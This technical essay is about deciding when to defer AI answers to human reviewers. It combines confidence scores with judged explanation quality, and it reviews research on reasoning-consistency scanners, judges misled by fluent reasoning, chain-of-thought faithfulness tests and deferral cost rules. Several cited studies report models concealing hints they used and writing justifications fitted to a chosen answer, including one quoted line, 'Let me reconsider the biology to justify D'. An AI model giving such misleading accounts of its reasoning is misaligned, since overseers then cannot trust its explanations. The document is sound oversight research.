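Some faults are easier to name than to grade. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a scanner that reads a finished transcript and labels any break between the reasoning and the answer. It does not check whether the answer is right. Claude Opus 4.6 works through the possible labels in a fixed order and stops at the first that fits:

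1. Not applicable: there is no answer.
2. Absent reasoning: the text does not engage with the question.
3. Contradictory reasoning: the text argues in incompatible directions.
4. Apparent confusion: the text is incoherent, without an explicit contradiction.
5. Reasoning reversal: the reasoning reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another.
6. Reasoning abandonment: the answer ignores specific points that the reasoning raised.
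7. Perfunctory reasoning: the text is too thin to have produced the answer.
8. Consistent: none of the above.

The order stops the judge from choosing a familiar label, such as reversal, when a less common one fits better. The scanner also has instructions not to penalise a model for considering several options before choosing one.

Santano tested the scanner on 60 transcripts, many of them real ones with a fault inserted by hand. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 0.96, and its recall, the share of faults it found, was 0.71. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, precision fell to 0.73 and recall to 0.63. Even Opus 4.6 gave none of the five contradictory transcripts the correct label, so contradiction was evidently hard to recognise, although it looks easy to define. A gate would not need the exact label as long as the scanner flagged the transcript as inconsistent.

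The scanner flagged inconsistencies in 0% to 26% of unaltered transcripts, depending on the model and the test. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 1% on open-ended moral questions and 26% on multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from. Most of the flags were for perfunctory or absent reasoning. Some of these may reflect what the provider returned rather than how the model reasoned. Gemini returned only a summary of its reasoning, and one flagged transcript from DeepSeek V4 Pro had an empty reasoning field. Unless a builder handles missing text separately, the gate will defer cases because of a software setting.

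An answer can also be good when the inconsistency is real. In one multiple-choice question, Gemini had to say where a piece of build-system code came from. In its reasoning summary, it first favoured pretraining data and ended by favouring an evaluation, but it answered pretraining. The scanner correctly labelled this a reversal. The answer may well have been right, though, because raw code files are common in pretraining data.

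### The rice question under each method

The table shows scores for both versions of the rice explanation. The scores assume a rubric judge that makes no mistakes and gives full marks on every axis except the one at fault, and they leave out the penalty P. The entailment figures are invented.

| | Bad division, answer 700 g | Correct working to 750 g, answer 700 g |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score Q | 0.88 | 0.81 |
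| Entailment probability of the explanation | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability that the explanation leads to 700 g | 1 | 0 |
| Scanner label | Consistent | Reasoning reversal |

Of the two errors, the scanner detects only the bad choice, and the entailment check detects only the bad division. The entailment check misses the bad choice because its prompt contains the question and the explanation but not the model's answer.

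The rubric covers both faults but gives little weight to either. Computation is half of the task score, which is a quarter of Q, so a completely wrong computation lowers Q by only 0.125. The answer bridge is a quarter of the general score, which is three quarters of Q, so an answer that contradicts its own explanation lowers Q by 0.19. With confidence of 0.95, the mismatch is 0.075 for the wrong computation and 0.14 for the contradictory answer. A gate that deferred at a mismatch of 0.20 would release both wrong answers unless the penalty P lowered Q enough.

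A weighted average suits training, where small differences in score are useful, but a gate must respond to a single fatal fault. A builder could keep the rubric but make the answer bridge a condition, as Xiong and colleagues already do with format validity, so that Q is zero whenever the explanation supports a different answer. A computation that software can check could also be a condition. The builder could instead replace the average with the lowest axis score, although one harsh label would then be enough to defer a good answer.

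### Testing the judge

All of these methods assume that the judge assesses what the explanation says, not how well it reads. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten judges whether they were certain that an answer was correct, first showing them only the question and answer, then adding the answering model's reasoning trace. Two of the question sets were factual and two were mathematical. Tu and colleagues sorted the judges into weak and strong by their size and their own ability to answer questions.

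Qwen3-8B answered short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got 23.2% right. The table shows how often a weak judge (also Qwen3-8B) and a strong judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

| Judge | Judge saw | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answer only | 50% | 16% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer and reasoning | 86% | 4% | 33% |
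| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer only | 29% | 9% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer and reasoning | 8% | 44% | 84% |

The reasoning made the weak judge much worse. If its verdicts set Q, most wrong answers would have a high Q and little or no mismatch, and the gate would seldom act on them. The strong judge became much better at catching errors, but it also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Its overall result improved because most of the answers were wrong. If 90% of the answers had been right, the judge would have wrongly rejected about 40% of all answers at the same rates.

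A high share of correct verdicts can also be misleading when most answers are right. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of grade-school mathematics questions correctly. When it judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its share of correct verdicts from 75% to 95%. But with the reasoning it passed 99% of the answers, and a judge that passed every answer would have scored 94%.

The strong judges did not improve consistently either. On a second set of factual questions, which require combining several facts, the reasoning barely changed GPT-4o's share of correct verdicts and slightly lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's. On Natural Questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 8 points when judging Qwen3-8B, gained nothing with Qwen3-14B, and lost about 3 points with Qwen3-32B.

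The worst results came when the judges read reasoning by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions sample correctly. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the answer, it accepted 12% of the wrong answers and gave the correct verdict in 90% of cases. When it also saw the reasoning, it accepted 63% of the wrong answers, and its share of correct verdicts fell to 56%. The share of wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from 17% to 87%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when its answer was wrong.

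This is a serious problem for a gate, because persuasive explanations are the ones that most need checking. It also suggests a simpler use for a strong judge, which is to have it assess the answer without seeing the explanation. That can be a valuable second opinion, but it does not score the explanation.

In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the number of bones in an adult skeleton. These changed the flow of the reasoning but not its support for the answer. With the statements at the start, GPT-4o passed 18.4% of the answers, down from 48.6%, and Qwen3-8B passed 61.0%, down from 91.0%. With the same statements at the end, the models passed 39.2% and 86.0%, respectively. Making the inserted statements false usually lowered the pass rate further, but adding more false statements did not lower it steadily.

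The judges in these tests had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and newer models may be harder to mislead. But polished text has also misled judges that did reason first. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a conventional forecasting program to predict a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of the forecasts, using a method that had scored highly for quality in an earlier study. The same two models then acted as judges.

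In one experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the program's inputs, making past consumption unusually low in cold seasons and unusually high in warm ones. The judges saw the inputs, the forecast and the program's usual error, then decided whether the forecast was reliable. They flagged 30% of the forecasts made from corrupted inputs when they had no explanation, and only 15% when they had one. With normal inputs, they correctly accepted 95% of the forecasts without an explanation and 98% with one. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept forecasts, whether the inputs were normal or corrupted.

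Another experiment swapped the explanations so that each forecast came with text about a different week. The judges estimated the size of the forecast's error and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. The increases in confidence were small, and the one with the wrong explanation fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the judges showed little sign of noticing that the text was about another week.

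The explanations in this study described another program's forecasts for one household, not a language model's own answers. The experiment on corrupted inputs still tests something close to what a mismatch gate must do, because the judge had to detect that a fluent explanation supported a bad result.

### What to require of a judge

A builder should test the judge on the same past cases used to test the confidence figure, and measure two error rates separately: how often it gives wrong answers a high Q, and how often it gives right answers a low one. An overall accuracy figure can hide either. The first rate will be imprecise if the sample contains few wrong answers. For example, if the judge gives a high Q to 12 of 45 wrong answers, the measured rate is 27%, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 41%.

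The judge should assess the same cases with and without the explanation. If it catches fewer errors with the explanation, the explanation is misleading it, and the builder should use the judge's verdict on the answer alone or find another judge. Tu and colleagues argue that a model that cannot tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to assess the reasoning behind it reliably. This is a reason to choose a judge at least as capable in the subject as the model it is checking. Their results with DeepSeek's reasoning suggest that even such a judge needs testing, especially after the answering model is upgraded.

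The builder can test the judge in two ways without an answer key. The first is to swap explanations between cases, which should lower Q sharply because text about another question cannot support the answer. If Q stays high, the judge is rewarding fluent text. The second is to insert a true but irrelevant sentence, which should barely change Q. If Q changes much more than that, the judge is grading style.

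Showing the judge less of the text can help. Do and colleagues had judges score each step using only the question and the earlier steps, so that later steps and the final answer could not influence the score. On grade-school problems, this raised agreement with human labels of step correctness from 63% to 90% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, and from 90% to 93% for GPT-4o. It did little for relevance and coherence. The method requires one judge call per step, which is probably worthwhile for a small judge and optional for a strong one. It also requires a separate call to check whether the answer follows from the last step.

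The judge should not see the model's confidence figure either. A judge that is shown a confidence of 95% may raise its score to match, which would shrink the mismatch in the very cases that should go to a human.

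## Does the explanation show how the answer was reached?

A judge can find a bad step in an explanation but can't tell from the text alone whether the model used the steps it gives to reach its answer. To test this, researchers plant a hint in the question and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the hint. They also shorten or corrupt the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

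Most of this work concerns chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for calling such reasoning a faithful explanation in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on those steps and not on something else, the text must include every important cause, and the steps must be sound. They do not apply the last condition strictly, because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

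### Planting a hint

The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete explanation should mention it. The score is the share of these switches in which the model acknowledges the hint.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes a mathematics question that Llama 3.1 8B answered with E without a hint. When given a hint pointing to the correct option, B, the model wrote a tidy derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. Nothing in the derivation would make a reader suspect that the model had been given one.

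Turpin and colleagues used a subtler cue in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option with that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a long trace is not evidence of faithfulness.

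Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. These rates are approximate because they depend on the method used to judge the traces. When Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

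A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts. This is the most useful result for a gate, because a judge that reads only the explanation in the final answer would miss most of the evidence that a hint had influenced the model.

Models hide their use of a clue less often when the clue takes work to use. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested three models on mathematics problems they could not solve unaided. METR gave the models clues to the answers, some of which were too complex to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with these complex clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps it took to decode the clue nor mentioned using it.

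In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but seldom did so with hints that required computation. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer should be A, then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." This line shows the model changing its reasoning to fit a chosen answer, so a judge that saw it would have good reason to send the case to a person.

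Reasoning that fails a hint test may still have contributed to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

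Truncation tests whether the later steps matter. The experimenter stops the reasoning partway, makes the model answer immediately, and compares this answer with the one it gave after the full trace. Corruption tests keep the text but change numbers or insert mistakes. Both tests require reasoning written before the answer, so they cannot test an explanation written afterwards. Ye and Durrett studied this difference in order. Lanham and colleagues used both truncation and corruption on Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). According to Young's summary, how much the reasoning determined the answer varied greatly between tasks.

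Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, truncated traces after every sentence to find the one that produced the largest jump in the model's confidence. They call this sentence the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B typically reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the test, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After that, the models often questioned and rechecked the answer, but their confidence in it stayed high.

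Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in traces from gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the text after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the text before the boundary intact and changed 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they changed half of the numbers instead, these rates fell to 27% and 72%. The text after the boundary therefore mattered much less, but it still had some effect.

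These results come only from traces in which the reasoning clearly helped, because Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that the model could answer correctly without it. They show that a judge should not raise Q just because a trace ends with a long recheck, since the recheck may have had no chance of changing the answer, but they do not establish that most reasoning is for show. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that cutting late steps did no harm on tasks where the model settled its answer early, but removed useful computation on tasks where it was still working out the answer.

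Both methods can mislead. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished trace mostly follows the line that states the answer, not the steps before it. If so, corrupting a step but leaving the line "the answer is 12" in place would make the step look irrelevant, even if the model had needed it to reach 12.

Angdembay and colleagues found a worse problem with a score that measures the average change in the answer's probability when one step is removed. A larger change is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation, but compared with human labels of faithfulness, the score's AUROC was 0.349, well below chance. They suggest that a model that has solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while a justification built around a fixed answer fails without it. Before using such a score as Q, a builder should check whether higher values mean more or less faithful explanations.

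### What a gate needs from an explanation

A gate does not have to know how the model reached its answer. The argument for using explanations anyway has three premises:

1. The gate needs Q to be informative about errors. Among answers with similar confidence, wrong ones must tend to have a lower Q than right ones. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness.
2. An unfaithful explanation can meet this requirement if the model finds wrong answers harder to defend than right ones.
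3. An explanation stops being informative when the model can defend any answer equally well.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 95% confidence and gets 80 right. It writes a strong explanation for 90% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. A gate that defers answers with weak explanations sends a reviewer 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and the error rate among the released answers falls from 20% to 10%. The result is the same whether the model wrote its explanations before or after settling on the answers. Now suppose it writes a strong explanation for 90% of its wrong answers too. The gate then defers 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and the error rate stays at 20%, as it would on average if ten answers were deferred at random.

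The first premise is mostly a matter of logic, because faithfulness concerns what caused the answer, while informativeness needs only a correlation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also notes that reasoning can correlate with an answer without causing it. An explanation can also be faithful without being informative, because a model can faithfully report how it reasoned from a false belief. If the judge shares that belief, the explanation gets a high Q.

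In METR's work, OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and had to decide whether the solving model had used one. It recognised 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the others. The detection rate was still 99% for clues so simple that the models often did not mention them. This is strong evidence that unfaithful text can reveal the use of a clue. The test did not require o3 to spot errors, because the clues gave the right answers.

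Examples from Barez and colleagues show that different kinds of unfaithfulness would affect a gate differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up a rough sum of nearby numbers, but described the carrying method taught in schools. That explanation is unfaithful, but the method it describes is valid, so a gate should release a correct answer that comes with it. Another model might miscalculate the long side of a triangle as 16 cm, then use the correct 13 cm in the next step without comment. A strict judge would send this correct answer to a reviewer. The dangerous case is a model that works backwards from a hint. In one trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", the model invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4. If such a hint were wrong and the invented value looked plausible, the gate would release an error.

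### Are wrong answers harder to defend?

The best direct evidence for the second premise comes from the human labels that Angdembay and colleagues analysed. They cover 1,303 explanations by four models, the newest of which is Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation labelled faithful | 682 | 281 |
| Explanation labelled unfaithful | 107 | 233 |

Deferring every answer whose explanation was labelled unfaithful would send 340 cases to a reviewer and catch 233 of the 514 errors. Picking 340 cases at random would catch about 134. So the labels are informative, but 55% of the wrong answers had explanations labelled faithful, and this rule would release all of those without review. The labelling scheme also recorded whether each answer was right, so annotators may have been more likely to call an explanation unfaithful when they knew the answer was wrong.

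A deployed gate has no human labels. When GPT-4o mini scored the same explanations for unfaithfulness without seeing the correct answers, its scores predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.684. This is higher than many of the AUROCs for small models' stated confidence, but it doesn't show whether the scores identify errors that confidence misses.

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) mapped which earlier steps each step or answer needs for support, and measured how much the model also relied on the rest of the reasoning. Suppose an answer of 750 g needs only the line "ten people need 750 g". If other earlier text also influences the model's choice, that influence counts as unfaithful. On mathematics and questions that combine several facts, the model's predictions were consistently more uncertain when there was more unfaithful influence on the answer, but the link with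 wrong answers was weak or inconsistent. An unfaithfulness score like this could therefore mostly duplicate a good confidence figure.

An experiment with hints had a more encouraging result. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A judge that looked for acknowledged hints would therefore have found nearly all the harmful ones, where the evidence was most needed. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of puzzle.

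Other experiments come closer to the third premise, that a model can defend anything. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. A separate judge, which had the worked solutions, marked the responses. The table shows the results when the prompt asked for an explanation.

| | Without the passage | With the passage |
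|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The irrelevant passage caused many more wrong answers but hardly affected coherence. Even if every incoherent response with the passage was also wrong, about 70% of the wrong answers still followed from the model's stated reasoning. A gate that checked only whether the answer follows would have released them. The match with the worked solution fell almost as much as accuracy did, so a judge with that solution could detect the errors. A gate's judge has no worked solution, so it needs enough knowledge of economics to find the bad step itself.

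Models can also justify decisions they did not make. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) had three models explain wrong actions by a separate automated agent in an electricity task. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each wrote a fluent justification in 16 of 20 cases, and a Gemini model did so in 19. For example, they described the wrong action as cautious about cost or as a way to smooth demand. The figures they quoted were correct, so checking them against the input would have found no errors. The models are old and the sample is tiny, but the rate is still worrying.

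Self-criticism is not a reliable sign of a good answer either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six recent models tried to pick out a teenager's writing, then explained their answers after learning which was correct. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, and 68 of its 114 explanations mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping. But in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. A judge should not raise Q because an explanation sounds humble.

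Together, these results support the second premise only for some kinds of check. Wrong answers are often hard to defend with correct facts and steps, but easy to defend with a coherent story. Q is therefore more likely to be informative if the judge can verify the explanation's content, and if the model had to work through the problem in writing.

### Early commitment and flawed reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before it reasons, the rest of the trace may contain visible flaws. Gai, Zeng and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, the source of the murder example. They used two models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

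They cut each trace at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%. At each point they had the model answer immediately, several times, and recorded how often its answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. The eleven resulting rates form a confidence trajectory, where "confidence" means agreement with the final answer, not a score in the model's output.

They then calculated the rank correlation between agreement and position in the trace. If agreement rises at every point, from 10% to 100%, the correlation is 1. If it stays around 95% with no trend, the correlation is near zero. A correlation below 0.4 counts as premature confidence, and anything higher counts as gradual. Because ranks ignore the size of a change, a steady climb from 92% to 100% would also count as gradual, even though the model had settled on its answer from the start. A second measure that uses the size of the change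 agreed with the first on more than 87% of traces.

To find flaws, Gai and colleagues used another model, o3-mini, as an auditor. It worked in two stages:

1. It split the trace into single statements and labelled each as a fact from the question, an inference, a rule or a remark about structure.
2. It checked facts and inferences against the question, and inferences also against the earlier statements. It marked each flaw as critical, major or minor.

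The flaws include misreading the question, ignoring strong evidence, drawing an unsupported conclusion, contradicting an earlier statement, and giving an answer that the reasoning does not support.

The table compares early and gradual commitment on four tests: CSQA (common sense), GPQA (graduate-level science), LSAT (law school admission questions) and MuSR (long stories such as murder mysteries).

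| Test | Flaws per trace, early | Flaws per trace, gradual | Traces with a flaw, early | Traces with a flaw, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

The difference is large on CSQA, moderate on LSAT and small on GPQA and MuSR. On CSQA, it shrinks when the groups are split at a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.4, with values of 0.24 and 0.19. On MuSR, the order of the two groups reverses at some cutoffs. Early commitment is therefore a useful warning of flawed reasoning on common-sense questions, but the evidence is weak for long stories.

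Among correct CSQA answers, 10.0% of the traces with early commitment had a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the others. Worse reasoning behind wrong answers therefore cannot fully explain the link between early commitment and flaws. This is good evidence that early commitment affects the text.

The auditor also makes mistakes. One CSQA question asks which ideas a man called James might not like. The model wrote that he would probably favour the "control model" option, then chose "manual". Gai and colleagues say this answer contradicts the model's reasoning. But as quoted, the answer is consistent with the reasoning, because James would not dislike an idea he favours.

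Gai and colleagues also retrained smaller models with a reward that penalised early commitment. On hard arithmetic puzzles, accuracy rose from 19.1% to 61.1%, and the share of flawed traces fell from 93.5% to 45.5%.

On MuSR, 67.2% of the correct answers had at least one flaw in their reasoning, and 18.7% of the wrong answers had none. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 such questions right, and a gate defers every answer with flawed reasoning. The gate would send the reviewer about 40 right answers and 33 wrong ones, and release the other 7 wrong ones. Deferring 73 answers at random would catch about 29 errors, so checking the reasoning catches only three or four more. The absence of a flaw ranks right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.57.

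These two figures are not quite consistent with the table. They imply that at least 67.2% of all MuSR traces had a flaw, but the table shows a lower rate in both groups. The figures may come from different sets of traces, so the calculation is only approximate. A different auditor would not necessarily help. DeepSeek-R1, used in place of o3-mini, found a flaw in every MuSR trace, so a gate that deferred on any flaw would have sent every case to a person.

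Counting only critical flaws, those likely to change the answer, would remove less than a third of the MuSR flaws, because o3-mini marked about 70% of them as critical.

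## Combining the two scores into a deferral rule

The gate has to combine a case's confidence figure, C, and its explanation score, Q, into one decision. A rule that starts from the consequences of each possible decision is better than the obvious method of subtracting Q from C, which usually works poorly.

### The cost rule

Deferral is worthwhile when it prevents more expected loss than the review costs. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state this as Chow's rule: defer when the expected loss from the model's answer, minus the expected loss from the expert's, is at least the cost of calling the expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) had already given the model and the expert separate costs in this way. If every error costs L, a review costs c, the model is wrong with probability p and the reviewer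 with probability e, the rule becomes:

defer if (p − e) × L ≥ c

Suppose an error costs £40 and a review costs £10. If the reviewer is never wrong, the gate should defer any answer with at least a 25% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, that threshold rises to 30%. If reviews were free, the gate would defer whenever the reviewer was at least as likely to be right as the model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) works with this free-review case.

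DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the matching threshold for confidence. If confidence is calibrated and the human is always right, the gate should defer when confidence is below 1 − c/L, or 75% in this example. They also prove that a constant bias in confidence raises the expected cost. A model that is overconfident by 10 percentage points reports 75% when it has a 65% chance of being right, so the gate releases answers with up to a 35% chance of error.

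It is better to apply this rule in code than to ask the model to do it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a prediction task and told them how accurate a simple predictor was on similar cases, then let each model act on its prediction or escalate to a human. They estimated that GPT-5-mini would escalate half of its cases at a stated accuracy of 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, would do so at 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating raised the share of its decisions that were optimal under that ratio only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Turning on extended reasoning as well raised the share to 78.8%.

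After fine-tuning on worked cost calculations, the same model made almost no mistakes. But when the experimenters removed the accuracy statement from the prompt, it made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. Estimating p is harder than doing the arithmetic.

Organisations that cannot put a price on an error can instead fix a target accuracy or the number of reviews. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) fixes a target accuracy when it passes uncertain verdicts from one automated judge to a stronger one. Either way, the gate needs a way to rank cases.

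### The probability of error given both scores

The best order for deferring cases is by their probability of error given all the information available to the gate, which here is p(C, Q) = P(wrong | C, Q). If a gate releases an answer with a 30% chance of error and defers one with a 10% chance, swapping them lowers the expected number of released errors by 0.2 without changing the number of reviews. No such swap can improve a gate that already defers the riskiest cases first. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) credits the original proof to Chow.

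Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the same order from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about choosing between two hypotheses. They divide how common a set of observations is among right answers by how common it is among wrong ones, and defer the cases with the lowest ratio. Any formula that ranks the cases in the same order works equally well as a gate. That order is enough when the number of reviews is fixed, but applying the cost rule requires the actual probabilities.

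The reviewer's mistakes do not change the order if they are equally likely on every case. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves a similar result for deferral to a second model. It also describes how confidence alone can fail when the second model is a specialist that does well only on some inputs.

The table splits 1,000 invented answers by whether C and Q are high or low, to show what the best order achieves.

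| | High Q | Low Q |
|---|---|---|
| **High C** | 700 answers, 35 wrong (5%) | 100 answers, 40 wrong (40%) |
| **Low C** | 120 answers, 30 wrong (25%) | 80 answers, 48 wrong (60%) |

The answers contain 153 errors. Suppose reviewers have time to check 200 answers and correct every error they see. A low-confidence gate sends them all 200 low-confidence answers, which catches 78 errors and releases 75. Ranking the four cells by error rate sends them the 80 answers with two low scores, then the 100 high-confidence answers with poor explanations, then 20 of the low-confidence answers with good explanations. This catches 48 + 40 + 5 = 93 errors and releases 60.

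To catch the extra 15 errors, the gate has to release 100 low-confidence answers, about 25 of which are wrong. An organisation might find this hard to defend after an incident, even though the gate makes fewer errors overall.

The organisation could avoid the choice by deferring every low-confidence answer and every mismatch. That would take 300 reviews and release 35 errors. The fair comparison is with a confidence gate that also defers 300 answers. If the extra 100 were chosen at random from the high-confidence answers, that gate would release about 66 errors.

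Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, add the option of rejecting an answer without consulting anyone. They show that with a calibrated score, the best policy rejects answers below a lower threshold, releases those above an upper one, and sends the rest for review. A gate with this option could return answers with two low scores to the model for another attempt and save reviewers' time for answers that are more likely to be usable.

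### Comparing the rules

In practice, the gate has no table of true error rates, so it needs a formula or a fitted model. Six rules are worth comparing:

- The gap is max(C − Q, 0), and the gate defers the largest values first.
- The absolute gap is |C − Q|, again with the largest first.
- The standardized sum subtracts each score's average, divides by its standard deviation and adds the two results. The gate defers the lowest totals first.
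- The product of doubts is (1 − C) × (1 − Q), with the largest first.
- A logistic model estimates p from C, Q and an interaction between them, using past cases with known answers.
- The two-step rule defers low-confidence answers first, then high-confidence answers with a low Q.

We can apply the formulas to the 1,000 answers by setting high confidence to 0.95, low confidence to 0.60 and a high Q to 0.90. The judges that Xiong and colleagues tested differed widely in how generously they scored, so the table includes a strict judge, which gives weak explanations 0.30, and a lenient one, which gives them 0.60. Each figure is the number of errors caught with 200 reviews, with ties broken at random.

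| Rule | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 78 | 78 |
| Gap | 89 | 45 |
| Absolute gap | 79 | 65 |
| Standardized sum | 93 | 93 |
| Product of doubts | 78 | 78 |
| Logistic model with interaction | 93 | 93 |
| Two-step rule | 78 | 78 |

### Why the gap ranks cases badly

Xiong and colleagues designed the gap for training and used its average absolute value to measure misalignment. They did not propose using either to decide when to defer to a human.

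The gap works well with the strict judge, but with the lenient judge it catches far fewer errors than confidence alone, even though both judges rank the explanations in the same order. The lenient judge gives the answers with two low scores a Q of 0.60, which equals their confidence, so their gap is zero. The gate releases all 80 of them, including 48 errors, and sends 100 answers with two high scores to review because their gap is 0.05.

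The same fault appears with just two answers. An answer with C = 0.95 and Q = 0.60 has a gap of 0.35, and one with C = 0.40 and Q = 0.30 has a gap of 0.10. A gate that deferred at a gap of 0.20 would send the first to a reviewer and release the second, even though the second scores lower on both C and Q. The absolute gap has this problem too, and it also treats low confidence with a good explanation the same as high confidence with a poor one. With the strict judge, it gives a gap of 0.30 to both low-confidence cells, although their error rates are 25% and 60%.

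Research on a different allocation problem also suggests that the size of a disagreement is a poor guide to when to ask a human. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) had language models score conference papers on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and studied which aspects to ask a human about. With human input on three well-chosen aspects, the researchers could predict a paper's final score almost as well as with input on all ten. Rules that chose aspects based on disagreement between the model and the human did substantially worse.

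Tan and colleagues' explanation is that a model can be consistently too generous and still rank papers as humans do, in which case a human adds little. They used a language model to extract the human scores from existing reviews, so this was not a live test, but the argument also applies to a gate. If a judge scores every explanation 0.3 too low, every gap grows by up to 0.3, and the increase gives no information about which answers are wrong.

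When nearly every confidence score C is 0.99, the gap is close to 1 − Q, so a trial of a "mismatch gate" on such a model is in effect a test of Q. The gap also does little harm if the gate applies it only to high-confidence answers, because C hardly varies among them.

A rule that depends on the gap itself would be right only if higher confidence meant more error among answers with the same Q. At Q = 0.30, the gap is 0.65 when C is 0.95 and 0.10 when C is 0.40, so the rule treats the more confident answer as riskier. In the example, this would be correct only if more than 60% of the mismatches were wrong. That could happen on trick questions built around popular misconceptions, where a model might be most confident when it repeats the misconception.

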